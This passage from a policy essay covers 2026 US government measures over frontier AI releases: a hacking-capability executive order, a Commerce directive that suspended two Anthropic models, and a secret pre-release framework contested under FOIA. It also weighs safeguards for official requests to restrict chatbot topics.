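All this assumes that the company decides what its filter blocks. In 2026 the US government gained considerable influence over which models companies could release, and to whom.

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that directed officials to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. By its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement and no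 right that anyone could enforce in court.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, citing national security, and told it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of such measures.

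The action took 18 days. By comparison, Commerce had invited public comments on its 2015 proposal to control intrusion software. An urgent danger may justify acting before asking for comments. But the users who lost access had no more say than someone whose question a filter refuses, and there were far more of them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". The administration approved the general release about 12 days later. The Center, a liberal think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only", since every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

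Commentators elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto preapproval regime. Courts might immediately stop a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute, as Just Security, a law and policy site, had argued. But export controls have a basis in statute, and a court has nothing to rule on when a company agrees to an informal request.

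### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the framework at the end of July and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order had made the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models secret but had not classified the framework itself. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and that it excludes open models. During the government's review, companies have to limit their employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

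Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that it did so because the government now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. Allen writes for the plaintiff, and his claim that the process lacks any legal authority is one side's view.

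The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index. One record is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft executive order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The stated grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

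Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would be useful to thieves, and so would the details of the benchmark. It is harder to see why all seven pages of a framework that the government had explained to selected companies should be too dangerous for anyone else to read. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted the models it covers, and who may see it, among the things outsiders didn't know. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

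### When officials choose the topics

Nothing published about the framework indicates that it includes a list of forbidden topics. The executive order covers hacking ability and early access. The clearest known case of official influence on a filter is still the hacking classifier that Anthropic trained while working with the government around the time Fable 5 returned.

Critics fear that such influence could spread. A government that can delay a product worth billions of dollars has a strong bargaining position, and it could ask for a filter on embarrassing subjects as easily as for one on nerve agents. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials could use pre-release vetting to extract concessions that restrict speech, and compares this with the Chinese government's control over what chatbots may say. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy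 to imagine" the administration secretly demanding unconstitutional limits on content, given the administration's earlier order against "woke AI". Neither has evidence that this has happened. But a user couldn't tell whether an official had asked for a refusal, and the company might not be free to explain.

This is also the best objection to a public board for refusals. A body that can order a filter loosened might later order it tightened, and a future government could use it to influence every chatbot at once. The Pathogen Data Board carries less of this risk because it would deal with a narrow class of new laboratory data. A board for refusals would need a similarly narrow remit, limited by statute to weapons capable of mass harm, and members whom a president couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome decision. It would be safer still if it could review restrictions but not impose them.

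Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power here. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

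The same safeguards could apply to filters. Each official request to block a topic could leave a record of the date, agency, legal basis and general subject, and expire after a few months unless renewed. If even the subject is sensitive, a court or congressional committee could see the record in private. Companies could publish the number of requests, as Google has done since 2010 for government demands to remove content. The count wouldn't reveal the topics, but a sudden rise would give Congress a reason to ask about the requests.
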